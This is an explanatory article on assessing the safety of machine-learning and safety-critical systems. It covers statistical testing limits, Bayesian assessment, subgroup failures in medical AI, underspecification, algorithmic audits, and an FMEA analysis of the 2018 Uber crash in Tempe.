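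Developers can't simply measure the dependence, because joint failures of a highly reliable system are as rare as the accidents they want to rule out. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once per 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once per 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably not produce a single joint failure. Developers who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate for the system that is more than 300 times too low.

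Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. They calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for t₀ hours without a failure should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving a further t hours. The chance that it lasts as long again is therefore one half, so the observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds on the next billion. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have essentially believed that claim before the test began.

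Such systems may be safe, but nobody can know from testing whether they reach their targets until they have been in service for a very long time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at safety integrity level 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. The zero-failure bound for that level's target rate is 300 million hours.

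One response is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants in the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate protection. Another response is to set a weaker requirement for the first years of service. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call this a political decision about acceptable risk, and argue that officials should make it openly rather than overstate the technical evidence.

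### Road deaths and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driving. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive that far without causing a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) had already reported an estimate of 300 million miles, which is higher mainly because it uses 99 percent confidence. It also counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes instead of deaths.

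The 275 million miles are a minimum. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for claims about vehicles that do sometimes crash.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
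| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the vehicles were only 5 percent better than people, showing a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. Even these distances are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

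Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe by test-driving them before release. Robotaxi companies released their vehicles anyway and have since driven distances on the order of 275 million miles. That is enough to compare their crash and injury rates meaningfully with those of human drivers, but far too little to measure the death rate with any precision. A single death would raise the minimum distance required from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

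In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND paper dated and lists problems that driving more miles would not solve. One is the choice of baseline. The human crash rate varies greatly with circumstances, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering comparison, for example by comparing their own low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk driving.

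### Starting from what the makers already know

The zero-failure bound leaves out everything the makers knew before the test. If they have worked through the failure modes, followed strict development methods and built in a second safeguard, it seems wasteful to judge the shuttle on its test results alone. Bayesian inference lets an assessor use this knowledge too. The assessor first states how probable different failure rates are (the prior), then uses the test results to calculate updated probabilities (the posterior).

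A prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. The assessor commits to one or two statements that the evidence supports and fills in the rest of the prior as unfavourably as those statements allow. Zhao, Robu and Flynn, with researchers at the London centre where Littlewood and Strigini worked, proposed a version for automated vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They offered it as a response to the infeasible mileages, for cases where the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the mathematics and set out further conditions for using the method on vehicles.

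A simple case shows how much prior knowledge can save. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the shuttle's failure rate is negligible and places the other 10 percent just above the permitted rate λ. A shuttle with a negligible rate is almost certain to run for t hours without a failure, and one at λ does so with probability e^(−λt). After t hours without a failure, the probability that the rate is negligible is therefore

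0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt))

This reaches 95 percent when e^(−λt) is about 0.47, which gives t ≈ 0.75/λ. The makers need 375,000 hours instead of 1.5 million, so the 50 shuttles finish in 1.7 years instead of seven. Placing the 10 percent just above the target is cautious because a much higher rate would probably show up as an early failure in the test.

The saving depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior probability that the rate is negligible | Failure-free hours needed for 95 percent | Years for 50 shuttles |
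|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.47 million | 6.7 |
| 80 percent | 0.78 million | 3.6 |
| 90 percent | 0.37 million | 1.7 |
| 95 percent | none | 0 |

An assessor who is 50 percent confident in the claim before testing needs nearly as many test hours as one who uses the classical bound. If the assessor is already 95 percent confident, no testing is needed and the claim rests entirely on that prior confidence.

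The amount of testing needed also depends heavily on what rate counts as "negligible". The rate from the makers' fault tree is more than half of what the criterion permits. If the assessor places the 90 percent at that rate, a good shuttle and a bad one behave more alike, and telling them apart takes 830,000 hours without a failure. The good shuttle would have only a 40 percent chance of running that long without one. If the assessor will say only that the rate is below the target, the most cautious reading puts it just below, and no failure-free test, however long, would raise the 90 percent.

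### What could justify the 90 percent?

The way the makers developed the shuttle is an obvious candidate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program contains no dangerous errors, and they called the probability of this the program's probability of perfection. Such evidence suits a prior with most of its weight on a negligible rate. But they found little hard evidence of how often good practice succeeds. Even users of IEC 61508 disagreed about what they could claim after following the methods for a given integrity level.

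A record of earlier projects could supply the missing number. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its past applications. An observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify claiming a 90 percent chance. But each of the eight systems must have been in service long enough to show that it achieved the required reliability, and the new system has to resemble them. According to the paper, no convincing measure of resemblance exists for software.

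Learned components make this harder. Zhao, Huang and colleagues remark that the prior knowledge such methods require is difficult to gather for machine learning. The shuttle's detector misses one person in 1,000, so it cannot be free of dangerous errors. The shuttle's makers could at most argue that the lidar stop function's software is perfect, and they would still need a separate argument about how the two safeguards fail together.

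A Bayesian 95 percent also means something different from a classical one. The classical figure means that if the failure rate were at or above the target, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5 percent of the time. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior and the evidence. In a group of 100 shuttle designs, 90 might have a rate just above the target and 10 might almost never fail. If all of them ran for 1.5 million hours, the 10 good designs would pass, and so would four or five of the bad ones by luck. Nearly a third of the designs that passed would be bad, although each had passed at 95 percent confidence.

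### What a software update does to the record

Developers rarely go seven years without changing their software. In his 2025 message, Koopman observes that every update or change in the environment could invalidate the experience gathered before it, and that updates may come weekly.

Even an update that corrects a known error can make a program more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that confidence in a fix seems to come only from running the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the errors each showed up only once per 5,000 years of execution. Removing one of those errors improves a program very little, and the change may introduce a worse one. Some large systems eventually reached a point where a fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to increase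 it.

A short trial of each new version provides little evidence about its failure rate. The 50 shuttles log a combined 4,200 hours in a week. Even if an update raised the failure rate to ten times the permitted level, the fleet would have a 92 percent chance of completing the first week without a failure to stop.

Discarding the whole record after a trivial change would be just as wrong. The case for keeping some of it is strongest when the change is small and affects a well-separated part of the system. If the detector and the stop function run on separate computers, an update to the detector should leave the evidence about the brakes and the stop function largely intact. Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of argument only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Retraining the detector fits that description poorly, because it can change the detector's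 output on images unrelated to the reason for retraining. The makers could run both versions on recordings of past encounters and examine every case where the outputs differ, but that covers only situations the fleet has already met.

Trend models are another way to use data from a changing system. Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. They tracked disengagements, when a human driver took over. They recommend using the models, with checks on their accuracy, to help plan tests. This is a more modest use than proving a very low accident rate.

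In Bayesian reasoning, releasing an update can lower the probability the makers assign to meeting their failure-rate target. Suppose that probability has reached 95 percent, and they release an update that they think has a 5 percent chance of pushing the failure rate just above the target. The probability falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. The earlier calculation also started at 90 percent, so the fleet needs more than a year and a half without a failure to get back to 95 percent. If the makers update every month, they can stay at 95 percent only if fewer than about one update in 550 has this effect. They would need very good evidence about their update process to claim that.

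### Releasing a system before the evidence exists

Only large-scale use can show that a new system is safe enough, but its makers are not supposed to use it on a large scale until they have shown this. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a way to decide whether to deploy without that proof. They argue that even if a developer could afford to collect the road evidence once, it probably could not afford to do so again for each periodic update.

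Koopman and Wagner propose that a developer may release a vehicle when there is good reason to expect acceptable safety, even though its safety could still turn out to be unacceptable. That expectation must be based on as much analysis, simulation and testing as practicable, and on rigorous engineering that follows established standards wherever they apply. Because confidence at release is lower, the developer takes on stricter duties afterwards, including close monitoring and prompt correction. Koopman and Wagner also require a strong safety culture and warn developers against setting low initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

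They illustrate the remaining uncertainty with a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data for a simulator and driven another 10 million miles to check the simulator's results. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The road data would miss about 18 of them, and the vehicle would meet one of those 18 about once every 5.4 million miles, with its response untested.

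Monitoring has to cover near misses, because waiting for crashes would be too slow and people would die. According to the fault tree, the fleet of 50 shuttles would fail to stop about once in four years, but the detector would miss someone about 22 times a year, and the stop function would nearly always stop the shuttle. If the detector were twice as bad as its makers believed, it would miss someone about 44 times in the first year, and they would probably notice. Near misses would provide much weaker evidence about circumstances that make both safeguards fail, since the stop function would have to work alone only about 22 times a year.

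The developer can also limit the damage by starting with a small fleet. If the shuttle's true failure rate were ten times the permitted one, 50 shuttles would fail to stop about four times in their first year, while five shuttles would fail to stop less than once in two years. However, collecting the same amount of evidence would take ten times as long with the smaller fleet.

The proposal is more honest than claiming proof that nobody has. Its weakness is that it sets no limit on how uncertain a developer may be at release. Passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while that uncertainty remains, but the developer, who benefits from early release, judges whether the expectation of safety is reasonable. An outside assessor could check the engineering and the monitoring plan, but would find it much harder to verify the safety culture that Koopman and Wagner's argument depends on.

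## What can a good average conceal?

The campus shuttle's detector misses 1 person in 1,000 on average. Many different patterns of misses would produce that average.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights | 1% | 5.05% | 0.0505% |
| All other times | 99% | 0.05% | 0.0495% |
| Overall | 100% | | 0.1% |

If rain does not affect the lidar or the brakes, the shuttle fails to brake in about 1 in 2,000 encounters on rainy nights and about 1 in 167,000 at other times. Rainy nights account for one encounter in a hundred but about half of all failures. The shuttle still meets its acceptance criterion, which limits only the overall failure rate.

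A random test would barely reveal the problem. Among 10,000 encounters, about 100 would fall on rainy nights, and the detector would miss about 5 of those people. The 95 percent interval for the rainy-night miss rate would run from roughly 2 to 11 percent. The makers could estimate this rate only if someone had recorded the weather and time of each encounter. Otherwise they would see only about 10 misses in 10,000, which is the rate they expected.

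### Groups with a high error rate

An average miss rate is a weighted sum:

average miss rate = sum over all groups of (share of encounters × miss rate in the group)

A group's misses cannot exceed the total number of misses, so its miss rate can be at most the average miss rate divided by the group's share of encounters. For a group that makes up 1 percent of encounters, an average of 0.1 percent allows a miss rate of up to 10 percent. If wheelchair users account for one encounter in 1,000, the detector could miss every one of them, detect everyone else, and still average 0.1 percent. This failure would show up in the subgroup rate, which is the number of misses in a group divided by the number of encounters with that group.

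Much of the evidence that such groups exist comes from medicine. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification means that a labelled class, such as "lung cancer", contains distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled, and a model may do badly on some of them.

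A striking example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Cases with a drain dominated the overall figure because they made up 80 percent of the total. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, which is of little use for finding patients who still need treatment.

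*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms (breast X-rays) at Johns Hopkins, where Transpara was in routine use. Transpara is a commercial program that grades each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Among women without cancer, it gave an elevated grade to 2.7 percent of those who had had no breast procedure, 5.9 percent of those who had had surgery, and 6.2 percent of those with a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast. The overall rate works out to about 3.4 percent, which is higher than the rate for the first group and well below the rates for the other two.

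The program found between 90 and 92 percent of the cancers in each of the three groups. But the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group 20, so the confidence intervals for those groups extend down to about 70 percent. Ambinder and colleagues therefore have very little evidence about missed cancers, though they have good evidence of more false alarms. Women in the two smaller groups were also older and more often had dense breasts, which may explain part of the difference in false alarms.

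Buyers can rarely look up such rates. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers products approved in Japan and reports that none of them came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity. Only three gave results by make of scanner. One of these, a lung nodule detector, produced 1.3 to 2.0 false positives per patient, depending on the make.

### How serious each error is

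An error rate gives every error equal weight. This is misleading for the pneumothorax model, because its errors were concentrated among patients with untreated collapsed lungs. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while one that already has a drain is usually harmless.

A severity-weighted loss corrects for this:

expected loss per encounter = sum over all kinds of error of (probability of the error × severity weight)

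Suppose the shuttle's makers give a miss at walking pace a weight of 1 and a miss at full speed a weight of 20. They are choosing between two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000. Nine in ten of the first detector's misses happen at walking pace and the rest at full speed, so its expected loss is 0.001 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.0029. The second detector's misses are split equally between the two speeds, so its expected loss is 0.0105, more than three times as much.

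The weights are judgements about harm, and they can determine which detector ranks higher. The makers should therefore set them before seeing the results. They can also publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Errors that cluster in time or place

The fleet of 50 shuttles has about 0.42 detector misses a week, or 42 in 100 weeks. These misses could fall randomly across the weeks, or they could come in bursts.

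| Misses in the week | Number of weeks, if spread by chance | Number of weeks, if clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 80 |
| 1 | 27 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 0 | 5 |

The five bad weeks in the last column have 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 misses. In the worst week, the lidar stop function has to prevent a collision on its own eight times, perhaps in the same fog each time.

Engineers and financial analysts describe bad periods with two measures. A tail quantile is the level that losses stay within for a given share of the time. The expected tail loss is the average over the worst periods:

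95 percent quantile = smallest number x such that at least 95 percent of weeks have x misses or fewer

expected tail loss = average number of misses in the worst 5 percent of weeks

The quantile is 2 for the spread-out misses and 1 for the clustered ones, so the clustered pattern looks better by this measure. But a quantile doesn't measure how bad the results beyond it are. The expected tail loss is a more useful warning because it does, and it is 2.2 misses a week for the spread-out pattern and 5.4 for the clustered one.

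Failures in clinical systems cluster by place. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 731 American hospitals use its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected the model's live predictions for 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the alert threshold at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases in each.

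| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Threshold (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

The model did better than its first version at every health system, so the average improvement was real. But large differences between systems remained, even though each had already tuned the model on its own past patients. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because the developer advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

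Performance can differ just as much within one hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

The result also depends on what analysts average over. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counted once. When each prediction is counted, staff would get about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the model picks out the right patients needs the first figure, while the second is more useful to a nurse who has to respond to the alerts.

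### A change in the operational profile

If the makers know the miss rate in each group, they can calculate the average for a new operational profile by changing the weights:

new average = sum over all groups of (new share of encounters × miss rate in the group)

Suppose the university extends the shuttle's evening service and the share of encounters on rainy nights rises from 1 to 10 percent. The detector is unchanged, but its average miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.55 percent. According to the fault tree, the shuttle would then fail to brake 5.6 times per million hours, nearly three times the permitted rate. It would exceed that rate once rainy nights accounted for more than about 2.8 percent of encounters.

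This calculation is valid only if the miss rate within each group stays the same. It also needs a rate for every group in the new profile. If the university opened a second campus in a snowy region, the makers would have no miss rate for snow.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, researchers set the alarm thresholds of three programs using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied those thresholds to the full screening population. The false-positive rates were 130 to 232 percent too high. The programs also detected 19 to 36 percent more cancers, so the mismatch shifted the balance between false alarms and detections rather than simply making the programs worse.

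Some measures change with the profile even if the model performs equally well everywhere. *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images* tested a program that recognises a rare hormonal disorder from photographs of hands. Its AUC was 0.90 at both test sites, but 93 percent of the people it flagged at one site had the disorder, compared with 44 percent at the other. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when the disorder is less common among the people tested. The published error rates imply that about 75 percent of those tested at the first site had the disorder and about 11 percent at the second.

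### What a trial of the average can establish

The strongest argument for relying on averages comes from randomised trials. In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

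In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The interval's upper limit, an 18 percent increase, met that standard, but the interval also includes no difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

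Other results favoured the AI group. Screening found 80.5 percent of its cancers, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both. Among the interval cancers, Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive ones in the AI group and 89 in the control group, and 38 larger tumours compared with 48. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

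A trial like this can capture harm from weaknesses that no analyst has discovered and that a list of failure modes would therefore omit, because the women harmed are in the trial and their cancers count in the result. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to record. A health authority considering the method for a similar population therefore has good evidence that total harm from missed cancers will not rise by much.

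The trial provides much less evidence about any small group of women. The published rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one arm and 93 in the other, too few to split into many subgroups. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Johns Hopkins used a release of the same version, where the program alone raised about twice as many false alarms for women with earlier surgery or a clip. Both findings can be correct, because the trial measured how radiologists and the program performed together across all participants.

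The result is also specific to the version that the researchers tested. The same comparison of versions found that Transpara 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1 percent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0 percent with the old version to 44.5 percent with the new one.

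Researchers don't always find groups for which a system performs poorly. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used 306,839 past British screening cases to compare AI as a second reader with two human readers. The AI method was at least non-inferior on every measure in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* also reports no notable differences between groups, but 25 of its 29 groups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. With numbers that small, a moderate weakness could easily go unnoticed.

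### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that two models with the same average performance often have different weaknesses, even when they are trained in the same way on the same data.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out test data. Developers can't use the score to choose between these models, so the one they get depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values before training.

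Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. If doctors draw ink marks around suspicious moles, every good model trained on those photographs will tend to rely on the ink, and all of them will do worse without it. With underspecification, some models rely on the wrong feature and others do not, even though their test scores are the same.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random seed for the last stage of training. The models performed almost identically on images from familiar cameras. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUCs varied more, and two models with nearly the same calibration on the four familiar cameras differed clearly in calibration on the new one. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the patients to whom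 it assigns a 30 percent risk have the disease. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, but the extra variation was larger than chance would readily explain.

In an experiment with ordinary photographs, researchers trained an image classifier 50 times with different random seeds. Its accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

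If the shuttle's makers retrain their detector, the new one could miss 2 percent of people on rainy nights and 0.081 percent at other times, or 8 percent on rainy nights and 0.020 percent at other times. Either would miss 0.1 percent overall. Subgroup rates measured on the old detector would not reveal which one they had, so they would have to measure again after every retraining. Training several detectors and comparing them in rain, fog and snow would also help. Wide disagreement in one condition would indicate that the training data do not determine how a detector behaves there.

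### Which groups should the makers check?

One objection to dividing data into groups is that anyone can keep dividing until some group looks bad. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as rain, darkness and whether the person is a child, define 59,049 possible groups, since each attribute can be present, absent or ignored. With enough divisions, each person the system missed becomes a group of one with a miss rate of 100 percent. Even 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm when no real differences exist.

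In the same study of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to classify skin conditions, and tested whether the models varied more on particular skin types than chance would explain. The p-value for one of the four skin types was 0.03. By chance alone, the lowest of four independent p-values would be that small about 11 percent of the time, so the researchers are right to call the result exploratory.

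A bad result for one group can also suggest the wrong cause. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that race and age no longer predicted false positives on mammograms after adjusting for other features, while dense breasts were associated with more of them. Developers trying to fix the program would therefore work on how it handles dense breasts. But a group of women who get more false positives is still worse off, whatever the cause.

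A better reply to the objection is to use the hazards to choose which groups to check, before anyone looks at the results. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-stage procedure for this that combines an FMEA with subgroup testing.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors define what the system is for and what harm it could do.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the system's place in patient care, list what could go wrong, and rank the risks.
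3. **Collecting evidence.** They gather the data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself.
4. **Testing.** They examine individual errors, measure performance in chosen groups, and try inputs designed to make the system fail.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether to retrain the system, restrict its use, add human checks or withdraw it.

The FMEA mainly affects testing. Hospital records usually include age and sex, but a group such as "X-rays with a chest drain" can be identified only after an expert has labelled the images. Labelling is expensive, so the auditors concentrate it on the highest-ranked risks. They rank risks by a risk priority number, which has known flaws, but Liu and colleagues use it only to help set priorities, not to measure safety.

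An audit of a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays shows why a list made in advance is not enough. The program's overall error rate was 2.5 percent. When the auditor went through the individual errors, patients with abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, kept appearing. The auditor then labelled all such cases in the data and found an error rate of 50 percent among them. This led to a proposal to monitor these patients and perhaps exclude them from the program's intended use.

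Liu and colleagues advise auditors to treat results from small groups as leads and to confirm them in a large enough sample. This largely answers the objection about endless slicing, because auditors can search as widely as they like for suspicious groups if they test each suspicion on new data before relying on it.

Developers will miss some groups even if they check every group they have listed and search for others. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of small differences in how scanners produce images, which can degrade performance without appearing in any log. Programs can search for unlabelled groups by clustering images according to a model's internal representation of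 them. But training tends to remove details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as scanner noise, from that representation, so it may lack the feature that would identify the group.

For the shuttle, an engineer who knows how headlights reflect off wet asphalt could put rainy nights on the list before any test. The makers could then stage about 1,900 encounters on a wet track after dark, enough to estimate a miss rate near 5 percent to within about a fifth of its value. If they sampled encounters at random instead, they would need about 190,000 to get that many on rainy nights.

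## Can failure modes be listed for behaviour that was learned?

The campus shuttle's FMEA worksheet already has two rows for the brakes. The analyst can start a row for the learned detector just as easily, but then does not know how to continue.

| Column | Entry for the detector |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Misses a person |
| Effect on the shuttle | Detector commands no stop |
| Worst effect on people | Shuttle kills a person in its path |
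| Severity | 10 |
| Cause | ? |
| Occurrence | ? |
| Detection | ? |
| Safeguard | Lidar stop function after a miss, nothing to prevent one |

An analyst can derive the first four entries from the detector's task without knowing how the detector works. The other entries require knowledge that the makers of a learned component usually lack.

Brake engineers find causes by examining parts. A hose carries fluid, so a leaking hose explains a loss of braking. The detector consists of a very large set of numbers that training adjusted together. Its developers did not assign any group of these numbers to recognise legs or wheelchairs, so when the detector misses someone, they cannot trace the error to a failed part.

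Analysts can't derive failure modes from requirements either. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, repeat an observation from earlier research that if developers could write a specification for a task, they might not need machine learning for it. Without a specification, analysts can't take each requirement and ask how the component could violate it.

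The occurrence rating assumes that each failure mode has its own rate. A hose is more likely to burst as it ages, and a morning pressure test can catch a slow leak. The detector, however, does not change from day to day, and it errs when it receives certain images. It misses 5.05 percent of people on rainy nights and 0.05 percent at other times, so its overall miss rate depends on the weather as much as on the program.

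Even a correct list of causes would apply to only one version of the detector, because retraining can introduce new failures. A detector retrained on more rainy-night images, for example, may handle rain better but start to miss people with umbrellas. Replacing a hose, by contrast, leaves the rest of the worksheet valid.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel, and its automated system was driving at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

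The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was normally to continue along its lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two gaps. The software stopped using an object's previous positions whenever its label changed. It also gave no goal to "other" objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

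| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
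| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. For more than four seconds, it tracked her walking towards the Volvo's lane but did not predict that she would enter it.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system gave her no alert. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system would sound an alarm and slow the vehicle only gradually. The Volvo hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

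The design depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, and about five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one.

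Investigators of the crash found no mechanical defect, and the automated system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. An FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed the problem, but one that covered the classifier's outputs could have listed "label keeps changing" as a failure mode. An engineer who traced its effect through the written rules would have found that the system discarded the evidence of the person's movement each time the label changed, without needing to know why the classifier kept changing its label for a woman with a bicycle.

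The hazard was also familiar to Uber, whose operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and whose training covered this. The company's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in such a crash and the software had never changed, the zero-failure bound would support only the claim that such crashes happen less than once in about 17,000 trips.

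Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also phased out the one-second delay. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber produced this result itself, on a case its engineers already knew, so it is weak evidence about failures they had not yet discovered.

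### Looking for the conditions that trigger a failure

The standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its introduction notes that the causes of these hazards are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning. In Tempe, the functional insufficiencies included the discarded positions and the lack of a goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

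The standard has developers describe the function, identify its hazards, and then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause those hazards. They can respond by changing the system, restricting its use or having it hand over control. They then test the hazardous scenarios they know about and estimate the remaining risk from those they don't.

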